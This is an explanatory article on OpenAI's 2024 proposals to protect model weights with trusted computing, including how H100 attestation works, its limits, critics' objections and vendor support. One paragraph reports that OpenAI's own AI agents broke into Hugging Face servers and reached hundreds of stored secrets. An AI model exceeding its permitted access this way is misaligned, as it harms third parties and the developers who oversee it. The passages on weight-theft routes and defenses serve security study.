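# OpenAI's 2024 proposals for securing AI infrastructure with trusted computing

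## What OpenAI proposed in May 2024 and why

OpenAI proposed six security measures for the data centers that train and run advanced AI models in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post published on 3 May 2024. The company was mainly concerned about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The measures included guards, audits, encryption inside AI chips and the use of AI by defenders.

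### Weights, chips and the three states of data

A language model produces text by doing arithmetic on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over weeks or months on thousands of chips, until the model predicts text well. The weights are then saved as files, which total hundreds of gigabytes or more for a leading model. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model without paying for the research, data and computing behind it, and without the monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

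The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). An accelerator sits in a server, the host, whose ordinary processor (CPU) copies the weights from storage into the accelerator's memory. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Developers rent much of the hardware for training and inference from cloud providers such as Microsoft. Each customer, or tenant, has a separate share of the provider's machines and networks that other tenants should not be able to access.

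The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group that promotes hardware protection for data, distinguishes three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption is routine for storage and networks. Data in memory is harder to protect because an ordinary chip needs unencrypted numbers to multiply them. The machine therefore decrypts the weights before using them, and anyone who can then read its memory can read the weights. (Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data, but it is far slower.) The European Union's data protection supervisor, in *Confidential computing*, gives cloud services as the typical case, in which organizations that move their processing out of their own data centers lose direct control of the data while it is readable.

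### The argument from availability

OpenAI's May 2024 post starts from the premise that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were already pursuing AI and would try harder as the technology grew in importance. OpenAI had shown the same concern in its July 2023 commitments to the White House, reproduced in its *Moving AI governance forward*, where it promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. The May post names no attacker and describes no incident, so readers have to take its premise largely on trust. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) later gave some support by mentioning a recent spear-phishing campaign, meaning fraudulent messages written for particular targets, against OpenAI employees.

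Model weights are "merely files that must be decrypted and deployed in order to ...", in OpenAI's words, so an intruder who compromises the systems that deploy them may be able to take them. The weights have to stay online because ChatGPT can only answer customers using machines that hold them, and researchers need them on research machines to develop new models. Attackers can target both sets of machines and the credentials that give access to them. OpenAI concluded that this need for online availability sets weights apart from other valuable software assets, and that conventional controls would be useful but not enough.

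OpenAI makes the comparisons in three footnotes. A root certificate authority has a key used to certify the identity of websites through a chain of lesser keys. Its owner can keep the key permanently offline, store it under guard in a special hardware module, and divide it by Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of holders must combine theirs to rebuild it. The owner of a cryptocurrency "cold wallet" can likewise keep its keys on an offline device. Keys that have to stay online can be kept in trusted platform modules (TPMs), which are small security chips, or in protected regions of a CPU, but OpenAI noted that these are "limited in their operations".

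The comparisons with root keys and cold wallets are sound, though OpenAI did not explain why. A root key can stay in a vault because it is rarely needed. It signs certificates for a few intermediate authorities, whose keys are used for routine signing and are easier to replace. A cryptocurrency exchange can similarly keep a small share of its coins online and the rest in cold storage. Model weights can't be divided this way because the model uses them to compute every answer.

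The comparison with hardware modules is weaker. A module protects a key by never releasing it. The computer sends in a document, and the module returns a signature. In principle, a developer could protect weights the same way, with text going in and text coming out. A TPM cannot do this because, as the Confidential Computing Consortium explains, it protects only keys and does not run arbitrary programs. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, can run such programs and protect other data. But in May 2024 TEEs were mostly a feature of CPUs, which are too slow for a large model, and OpenAI observed that the first versions for GPUs were only just reaching the market. This third contrast therefore describes a gap in the products of the time, which OpenAI proposed to close in the first of its six measures.

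The word "online" is also ambiguous. Every use of a model requires decrypted weights in a running machine, but that machine need not be on the Internet. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on US nuclear weapons, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network, for researchers from several laboratories. The weights had arrived in locked metal briefcases, with an OpenAI representative and armed security, according to a passage from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) that Teun van der Weij reproduced on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI allowed for such cases by writing that "nearly all" of the benefit of weights comes from online use, and one government supercomputer cannot replace a public service, which does need the Internet. But an unreleased model is used only by researchers,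 so the availability argument justifies decrypting its weights but not connecting them to the Internet.

Even customers of a public service need only the model's answers, not the file containing its weights. The weights are far larger than a cryptographic key or the text that the model normally sends out, so a cap on outgoing data can slow a thief down a great deal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme that checks a model's answers for hidden data, so that a theft that would otherwise take two days takes more than a year. The scheme covers only weights smuggled out inside answers, and it depends on a checking server that the attacker has not also captured. Still, both papers weaken OpenAI's rather quick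 inference that weights that can be reached are liable to be stolen.

The threat model also omits distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. The rival can gain much of the original model's ability this way without touching its weights. The law and policy journal Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to extract outputs, though outsiders can hardly measure how much the copying models gained. In September, US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude* (2026). The weak point in these cases is the models' public availability, which encrypting the weights does not address.

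### The six measures

OpenAI's proposals, in its own order, were these:

1. Trusted computing for AI accelerators: give GPUs cryptographic identities, so that a GPU can prove that it is genuine and weights stay encrypted until they reach a GPU that the developer has authorized.
2. Network and tenant isolation guarantees: let the most sensitive workloads run apart from the Internet, and keep the weights out of reach of other tenants and of the provider's own unauthorized staff.
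3. Innovation in operational and physical security for data centers: combine fortification, constant monitoring and two-person rules with newer ideas, such as a remote "kill switch" that isolates a site or wipes its data.
4. AI-specific audit and compliance programs: supplement general security standards with ones written for AI, so that developers have assurance about the providers that hold their property.
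5. AI for cyber defense: use AI to speed up security work and to sift records too voluminous for human analysts.
6. Resilience, redundancy and research: assume that individual controls will fail, build overlapping ones, and keep looking for ways around all of them.

These measures were mostly goals. OpenAI wrote that achieving them at the scale of advanced AI "will require research, investment, and commitment", and it called the success of confidential computing on GPUs, the technology behind the first measure, "far from given". Guards, two-person rules and general security audits were already established practice, and OpenAI was already using its own models to analyze its security records. It said it was building and investing toward the rest but gave no dates, sums or order of priority. It also invited outsiders to join its staff or apply to its Cybersecurity Grant Program. Nine months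 later, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI cited the post as part of its work on protecting weights and said it was "exploring novel controls".

### The controls OpenAI had in June 2024

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, published by OpenAI on 5 June 2024, is a better guide to what the company was doing at the time. It covers the supercomputers OpenAI used to train its models and run experiments. They ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's Entra ID service checked users' identities and flagged unusual logins. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for distributing work across many machines, assigned jobs and enforced rules about what each could do.

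OpenAI blocked outgoing network traffic (egress) by default, so a job could contact an outside address only if that address was on an approved list. OpenAI kept the list short by using private connections to cloud services where it could, and it also used private connections for storage that held model weights. It ran some higher-risk jobs in gVisor, software that adds a barrier between a program and the machine it runs on.

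People obtained access through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built for its own use. A researcher requested a role, which is a bundle of permissions, and AccessManager sent the request to the approvers listed in the resource's policy. Storage with model weights required approval from more than one person, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time. When a user searched for a resource in AccessManager, GPT-4 suggested specific roles that would grant access to it, so the user had less reason to request a broader role. People still made the decisions and could catch a bad suggestion. Changes to the code that configured the infrastructure also required several approvals.

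These are sensible controls against a stolen password or a single dishonest employee, but it is harder to judge how strictly OpenAI applied them. The company said its protections for weights "may include" those it listed, and it allowed exceptions where research required them, as long as other safeguards compensated. It withheld the details of its detection systems. It reported that a leading security consultancy had carried out a penetration test (a simulated attack with the owner's permission) on the research environment, but it did not name the firm or publish the findings.

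This was still a lot to disclose by industry standards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score on weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 66.7%, or two of three indicators. OpenAI met the indicators for a dedicated research environment and access controls, but missed the third because the researchers found no documentation of a program for detecting insider threats. The scores measure what companies publish, so a company with strong security that published nothing about it would score zero. The cutoff also excluded OpenAI's February 2025 update, which said the company was investing in insider-threat safeguards.

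### What the baseline left exposed

Nearly all of these controls govern who may fetch the weights and where data may go, so they offer much less protection once the weights have been loaded. Suppose an intruder gains administrator rights on a host in the research cluster. When an approved training job starts, the host fetches the weights, decrypts them and passes them to the accelerators. The intruder can then copy them from memory without sending AccessManager a request. gVisor would not prevent this, because it protects the host from the program, and here the intruder already controls the host. The egress rules would still restrict where the intruder could send the copy, provided that something other than the compromised host enforces them.

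The cloud provider is in a stronger position than any such intruder. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, a tenant in an ordinary public cloud has to trust the provider's hardware, its firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among tenants) and the system that manages them all. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's Azure to authenticate users and authorize access to the storage that held the weights. A dishonest Azure engineer, or a spy with that engineer's credentials, could in principle operate below the level of OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI addressed this risk in May, when it asked for weights to be inaccessible to unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians and to adversaries "abusing their credentials or suborning them". The June post describes no control that would guarantee this protection.

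The June post also doesn't cover the machines that serve ChatGPT's customers, where the exposure may well be greater. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, points out that during training the weights change constantly and stay on tightly controlled infrastructure. For inference, developers copy finished weights to many accelerators, often in other companies' hands, and leave them there for long periods. Attackers could reach them through other tenants' virtual machines, GPUs on the same internal network or devices that tap the wiring between chips. The paper describes the security of weights in accelerator memory as "largely unaddressed". That claim is also its argument for its own proposal, but the difference between training and serving is real. OpenAI has also since had to trust more cloud providers. Its advertisement for a *Software Engineer,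 Cloud IAM* described a team that protects weights across Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

Neither post considered the danger from the models themselves. In 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's repairs. The company required stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, redesigned network controls so that one compromised service would not by itself open a path to the Internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back standing privileges, the permanent permissions that expiring grants are supposed to replace. The need for these repairs suggests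 that OpenAI had not applied its June 2024 principles to all of its research systems, or had not kept doing so as those systems grew.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval, detailed logging, continuous monitoring and encryption "at rest and in transit" as protections for unreleased weights. The list does not include encryption in use. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so the company may still have this protection, but it does not claim there to have closed the gap that its first measure addressed.

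## How trusted computing would protect weights on an accelerator

OpenAI's first measure is meant to keep decrypted weights out of a host's memory. OpenAI wanted GPUs to be able to prove they are authentic and unaltered, and weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU. It also wanted each GPU to have a cryptographic identity, so that developers could encrypt weights, and customers could encrypt prompts, for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs.

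The post did not explain how to build any of this. The best-documented design is NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, though its documentation is patchy. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA meant the chip to work. Most of the software inside the GPU is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting traffic to the chip and reading patents.

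To protect weights, the H100 needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, such as AMD's with SEV-SNP or Intel's with TDX. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. In a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE, the CPU encrypts the memory and stops the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators from reading it. The program that serves the model runs inside this virtual machine and passes the heavy arithmetic to the GPU.

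### How a GPU proves what it is

A customer who asks an operator to run a program in a TEE needs evidence from the hardware that the operator has done so. Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that the operator's own assurance is worthless, because the customer wanted a TEE out of distrust of the operator.

An H100 proves that it is genuine with a pair of keys. The private key makes digital signatures, and the matching public key lets anyone check them. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each chip's fuses, keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. The fused key and the permanent boot code are the chip's root of trust. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU, and a chain of further certificates connects it to the company's root certificate. The verifier,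 the program that checks the signatures and certificates, uses its own copy of the root certificate so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Software that imitates a GPU fails these checks because it has no certified key.

A genuine GPU could still run malicious firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The H100 guards against this with secure boot, in which permanent code checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each later stage checks what it loads. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the GPU keeps a record of what it loaded, a process called measured boot. Each entry in the record, called a measurement, is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the measured component or setting changes.

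The verifier then requests an attestation report by sending the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU returns the number with 64 records of measurements, signed with an attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this key by mixing its fused secret with firmware measurements, and the fused identity key certifies it. The random number stops an attacker from reusing a report that the GPU produced before it was compromised. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its firmware and driver releases. It can run inside the confidential virtual machine or as a remote service run by NVIDIA. In both cases, the model's developer, as the "relying party", makes the final decision and can set a policy on which versions to accept.

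The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration but not the program that will handle the weights. The developer therefore also needs a report from the CPU, with measurements of the virtual machine's boot process, operating system and software.

### The encrypted channel and the protected region

The processor's TEE covers only the processor and the virtual machine's private memory. Data for the GPU travels over the PCIe bus, where the host can watch or alter it. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine therefore perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same number, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. They use that number to derive session keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these, for different engines, uses and directions of transfer.

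The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it and decrypts it internally. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The encryption also produces a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides count messages so that the host cannot record one and replay it.

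The decrypted data goes into the compute protected region, a part of the GPU's memory that a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing. Engines that compute on data in this region cannot use memory outside it, and engines that copy data encrypt whatever they move out. Gu and colleagues tested a related part of the firewall, which hides the registers through which a host controls the GPU. They read all 4.2 million positions in the register space and found that turning on confidential mode reduced the share returning a nonzero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. NVIDIA has not documented what those positions do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay open.

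### Loading a 500 GB model

As an example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than six, and a developer would probably use a server with eight. The first products did not support confidential mode across eight GPUs. NVIDIA's announcement of general availability covered a single GPU passed through to a virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues could use only one of the eight H100s in their test server in confidential mode. The example assumes that all eight work together, with the same checks for each.

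The developer first encrypts the weights file on its own machine with a random data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on such designs, recommends a key service, which holds keys and performs only a few operations with them. The service encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a second key that never leaves the service. The developer can then put the encrypted weights and the wrapped key in cloud storage. Someone who steals a disk or an administrator with access to the storage can't read the weights, although a thief might keep the file and try to break the encryption or obtain the key later. At this stage, unencrypted weights exist only where the developer trained and encrypted the model.

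Next, the cloud provider starts a confidential virtual machine from an image that contains the serving program. The image holds no secrets, since anyone who obtains it could extract them. The host fetches the encrypted weights and passes them to the virtual machine, but nothing on the server can read them yet, including the serving program. If a dishonest administrator started a modified image that copies the weights to another address, the processor would measure a different program and the next check would fail.

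For that check, the virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the processor's attestation report. It collects a report from each GPU over its encrypted session with that GPU, so the host cannot substitute a report from a genuine H100 elsewhere. It then sends the reports to the key service over an encrypted connection. The service verifies the signatures, compares the virtual machine's measurements with those of the build that the developer approved, and confirms that the GPUs are genuine, up to date and in confidential mode. The developer can instead have the serving program check the GPUs, because the service can confirm from the program's measurement that it is the version that performs this check. A compromised host can block or delay these messages, but it cannot forge a passing report without breaking the hardware or stealing a signing key.

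If everything matches, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the virtual machine's temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays this message too but cannot decrypt it. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the developer likewise releases the key only after attestation. The weights there are packed in an encrypted container image, a standard format for shipping software.

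The serving program can now decrypt the weights, and on the H100 it does so in the virtual machine's memory, before they reach any GPU. The processor protects that memory, so the host, the hypervisor and the cloud administrator still cannot read the weights. But OpenAI asked for weights to stay encrypted until they are on the GPU, and this design does not do that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the two designs. With two TEEs, the processor's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. With only the accelerator's TEE, the key goes only to the accelerator, and the processor passes along ciphertext that it cannot read. Decrypting on the processor adds a risk because, as Gu and colleagues point out, anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine has also defeated the GPU's protection. A flaw in either device is then enough for an attacker, and researchers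 have found a number of flaws in AMD's and Intel's processor TEEs.

In the last step, the serving program encrypts the weights again with the session keys and sends each GPU its share, which the GPU decrypts inside its protected region. This takes about two minutes at roughly 4 GB per second, which Nertney gives as the limit of the processor's encryption, and the delay occurs only when the developer loads the model. The weights are now in plaintext in the protected regions of eight GPUs, and in the virtual machine until the program erases them there. When the developer has finished, a reset destroys the session keys and wipes the GPUs' memory before another tenant can use them.

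This procedure would close the gap in OpenAI's June 2024 controls by stopping an intruder or cloud engineer with administrator rights on a host from reading the weights. Either could still shut the server down, because neither the processor's TEE nor the GPU's guarantees availability.

### Encrypting for particular GPUs

In the H100's documented design, the fused key authenticates the chip's reports, and the session keys protect data only on its way from the virtual machine. This is less direct than the third property suggests, which is that a developer could encrypt a file with a GPU's public key so that only that GPU could open it. A developer can still tie weights to certain GPUs by listing their certificates in the key service's policy and refusing to release the data key to a machine with any others. The effect is much the same while the service works properly. But because the restriction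 is in the policy and not in the encrypted file, the model can run on any GPU if someone steals the data key.

OpenAI also wanted customers' data to stay encrypted from the customer's device to the GPU that serves the request. An ordinary encrypted web connection ends at the service's front-end machines, where the operator can read the prompt. With attestation, the customer's software can request and check a report from the TEE, then encrypt the prompt with a public key from that report, so the front end forwards only ciphertext. On the H100, the prompt, like the weights, passes through the confidential virtual machine before it reaches the GPU. Customers also need to know that the attested program does not log their prompts, so someone they trust must usually be able to read its source code. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that such services fall short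 of true end-to-end encryption because users must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and systems that monitor for abuse.

### What attestation does not prove

An attestation report shows which code a machine loaded, but not whether that code is safe. If the approved serving program has a bug in how it reads prompts, an attacker could use the bug to run commands inside the virtual machine. Because the measurements were correct when the program started, the key service would already have released the key, and the attacker could read the weights from inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many places where such bugs could occur, including the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a widely used library for running models. Using a small program with few dependencies reduces the risk, but software that serves a large model efficiently is rarely small.

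Insiders can steal the weights more easily. If an engineer gets code that leaks them past review, for example by disguising it as a debugging feature, the next approved version will contain that code, and the developer's own list of approved measurements will include that version. Someone who compromises the build system can insert such code without changing the source that reviewers see. One defense is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and confirm that they get identical files. This catches tampering in the build but not flaws that reviewers missed in the source.

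The key service may be the weakest point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key service's policy to grant themselves access, all without touching the TEE. A provider that hosts the key service could in principle do the same, even though the scheme was supposed to exclude it. The developer can run the service on its own machines instead, but building a secure one and checking attestation reports correctly is hard. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. According to the white paper, RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers. Old approvals are also dangerous. If a developer retires a flawed serving program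 but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw.

None of this protects copies outside the scheme. If the developer trains the model without a TEE and keeps the original files or a careless backup, a thief will target those instead. OpenAI mentioned both research machines and those that serve customers, but confidential inference covers only the latter.

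The developer also has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the services that report revoked certificates. Someone who controlled NVIDIA's signing keys could certify malicious firmware as genuine, and the developer's verifier would accept it. Outsiders can check little of this. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's talks and patents are inconsistent on this point.

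The researchers examined six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of the messages they could inspect were mostly encrypted, but a hostile host could read some of the headers around them, and in one case could alter those headers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. These leaks reveal what the GPU is doing and roughly how much data it is moving, but not the weights. The sixth kind of traffic carries the weights and comes from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. That code is closed, so the researchers could only offer "reasoned speculation" about how it protects them. NVIDIA may well protect the weights properly, but there is less published evidence about this traffic than about the other five kinds, even though it matters most to a developer.

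A pilot in August 2026 ran into several of these problems. Google DeepMind (2026) let outside organizations test a Gemini model without showing them the weights or seeing their questions. The tests ran on a confidential virtual machine with one H100 in Google's cloud, and both sides had to approve the code before it ran (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Google wanted to keep some of its code secret, so the designers proposed restricting the hidden sections to approved functions with no network access, which would let evaluators trust code they had not read. This approach to unsafe code is promising, but adapting all of the model's software proved too much work, and the evaluators accepted that some code was neither inspected nor restricted. They also could not reproduce Google's builds of the virtual machine's operating system, and Google's own services signed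 and verified the attestation report, so Google supplied part of the proof that it could not see the questions. A developer that rents GPUs and relies on its cloud provider's attestation service is in a similar position.

Finally, the weights are unencrypted in the H100's memory while the model runs. Nertney explains that the memory is in the same package as the processor, where common physical tools cannot reach it, and that leaving it unencrypted lets the GPU compute at full speed. NVIDIA says the H100 is not designed to resist "sophisticated physical attacks", so a data center still needs guards.

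### The objection about control over hardware

Some critics read the first measure as a plan to control who may use AI. In May 2024, Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, published "OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs?!". His description, reproduced on Video Highlight's page for the video, called the plan "highly concerning" because only "authorized" parties would be able to train and run models. Video Highlight's summary adds that small companies might need approval to run AI on their GPUs, that shared standards could lead to regulatory capture, and that open weights need less protection because everyone already has them. Berman's newsletter, Forward Future, repeated the criticism in its headline, *OpenAI Went TOO FAR With Their "Security" Proposal*, and warned of "GPU Tracking, Inference Authorization".

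OpenAI's wording contributed to this, because it described weights "decryptable only by GPUs belonging to authorized parties" without specifying who would authorize them. In context, though, the sentence is about files that a developer has chosen to encrypt. The post describes weights as something that "AI developers may wish to protect", and the natural reading is that a model's owner decides which GPUs may decrypt it. A GPU that OpenAI had not authorized could not decrypt OpenAI's weights, but it could run Llama or any other model whose weights the GPU's owner had.

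The H100's design supports this answer. Attestation produces evidence, and whoever holds the secret decides how to act on that evidence. The chip checks NVIDIA's signatures on its own firmware, but that check does not cover the customer's model. Whoever runs the server can also switch off confidential mode, and Nertney describes the off setting as "standard H100 operation". An open-source developer who never requests a secret from someone else's key service does not have to produce an attestation report.

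Restricting which models a GPU will run would take a further mechanism. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post, suggests adding a safety check to NVIDIA's software or building it into the chips, the way Apple's processors reject software that Apple has not signed. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes accelerators that could automatically enforce international agreements on AI, using open-source mechanisms and rules that the parties set jointly. Both proposals would make the hardware enforce rules about AI itself, which OpenAI's post did not ask for.

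Berman's objection is therefore wrong about what OpenAI proposed, but a more modest version is harder to dismiss. *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a newsletter item from May 2026, argues that if regulators or large customers require attestation, companies will have to run their models on certified chips, whatever the chips themselves allow. NVIDIA can already revoke a GPU's certificate, after which the GPU would fail attestation but could still compute. Revocation does the owner little harm while attestation is optional, but a great deal if customers or the law require it. In its fourth measure, OpenAI did expect new "regulatory standards" for AI infrastructure, but it did not suggest that they should apply to everyone who owns a GPU. Whether attestation restricts competition will depend on how widely such rules apply and how many chip makers can meet them.

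## What chip makers and cloud providers have built

NVIDIA started researching confidential computing for GPUs about five years before OpenAI called for it. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 recounts learning at an October 2025 workshop that NVIDIA had begun six years earlier because one unnamed customer asked for it.

### The order of events

The engineers borrowed the idea from copy protection. NVIDIA's GPUs could already stop viewers from copying films by holding decrypted frames in a region of memory whose contents only the display hardware could send onward. The engineers used a similar region for private computations on Ampere, the generation before the H100, and tried the prototype with some of Microsoft's Azure customers. It kept data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. Late in the H100's development, the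 team asked for full hardware support and got it. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, customers had to wait until July 2023 for software that could use the confidential mode.

Several announcements came in the weeks before OpenAI's post of 3 May 2024. In March, NVIDIA presented Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, which would also encrypt traffic between GPUs. On 10 April, Lugani and Porter (2024) announced Google Cloud's plans for confidential GPUs in *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*. On 30 April, McDowell (2024) reported in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* that NVIDIA had made the H100's confidential mode generally available that week.

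Hopper and Blackwell therefore cannot have been responses to OpenAI. Later products could have been, but their makers give other reasons. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) present Google Cloud's new confidential services as a way to protect users' privacy and sensitive business data, and do not mention OpenAI. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes systems that Apple, Google and Meta already run to keep users' requests private, so companies with little interest in protecting OpenAI's weights wanted this hardware.

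Google's own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), are the most useful case for judging whether OpenAI's public call created demand, because Google did not offer a confidential TPU in May 2024. In October 2025, a Google representative at the workshop told elsiejang1 that TPUs still lacked the feature and that more demand might get it onto the company's roadmap. The representative may not have known about unannounced plans, but the remark suggests that OpenAI's call had not created enough demand by then.

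Other organizations were also calling for confidential computing. Later in May 2024, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" at its highest security level, and RAND's report on securing model weights said the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important. OpenAI buys enough hardware that it could have pressed its suppliers privately, but the public evidence suggests that its post endorsed a direction the industry had already taken.

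### NVIDIA: from one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's first generally available release covered only a single H100, while a leading model needs several GPUs. It also required particular server processors from AMD's Milan and Genoa lines or Intel's Emerald Rapids.

Those GPUs exchange intermediate results constantly, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA later added a protected PCIe mode for Hopper, which gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the switches that connect them. In this mode, traffic between the GPUs and the CPU is encrypted, but traffic among the GPUs is not. Software on the host cannot read the NVLink traffic, but someone who managed to tap the wiring inside the server could.

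Blackwell removes this weakness by encrypting NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA says the chip runs at nearly the same speed with encryption as without. In July 2025, more than a year after NVIDIA's announcement, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) still described Blackwell as forthcoming and reported that NVIDIA was gradually adding support to its drivers. By June 2026, according to Lugani and Narjala, Google Cloud was using confidential Blackwell GPUs to support Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

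NVIDIA announced the next generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026. Its NVL72 system puts 72 GPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says confidential computing covers the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink connections between them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale platform with this protection, which implies that its 72-GPU Blackwell racks did not have it. A rack could hold several copies of the 500 GB model from the earlier example, so a developer would no longer have to choose between confidential mode and serving a very large model at full speed.

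The generations differ less in how they handle memory. NVIDIA left the H100's memory unencrypted because it shares a package with the processor, but that reason does not apply to every later product. The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell GPU that Google Cloud offers in confidential mode, has separate memory chips on the circuit board around the processor. Lugani and Narjala mention encryption of data traveling between the CPU and this GPU, but not of the GPU's memory. A developer worried about physical attacks would want to find out whether that memory is encrypted before putting valuable weights on one.

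### AMD and Amazon

AMD has long sold processors with TEEs, but its Instinct accelerators had none when elsiejang1 surveyed the market in early 2026. The accelerators can instead use an extension called SEV-TIO, which lets a confidential virtual machine check a device's identity before accepting it and encrypt the traffic between them. This protects weights on their way to the accelerator. After they arrive, their security depends on the processor's TEE and whatever ordinary protections the accelerator has.

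The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic calls this approach bridging and distinguishes it from native support within the accelerator. It treats bridging as a fallback and warns that it may leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations. This difference matters for OpenAI's proposals because the first property OpenAI listed was that the accelerator itself should prove its authenticity and integrity.

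Amazon relies on Nitro, a system of dedicated hardware and software that isolates virtual machines from each other and from Amazon's staff. A customer can have Nitro attest which software is running before releasing the key to a model's weights. According to elsiejang1, Nitro's enclaves have historically run only on CPUs, and Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, have no documented equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode. Customers who rent NVIDIA GPUs from Amazon can use NVIDIA's protections as well as Nitro's.

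The survey cites the lack of encrypted memory as evidence that Trainium and TPUs fall short. This is not a good test, because the H100's memory isn't encrypted either, as elsiejang1 acknowledges elsewhere in the post. The H100 has a hardware barrier around its memory and provides a signed report that the barrier is on. Trainium's public documentation doesn't show that Trainium has both.

This uneven protection matters to developers that use many kinds of chips. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI made agreements with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025 to add to its NVIDIA hardware. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can look for it on the least protected chip. A developer can keep its most sensitive models on confidential-computing hardware, but this gets harder as it uses more suppliers.

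### Whether Google's TPUs support confidential computing

Sources disagree about whether TPUs support confidential computing, partly because they mean different things by "support". Google (2025) listed an "integrated root of trust" among the features of Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in slides from the Hot Chips conference. A root of trust does not by itself keep the host out of the chip's memory, but some readers took the listing to mean that Ironwood had confidential computing.

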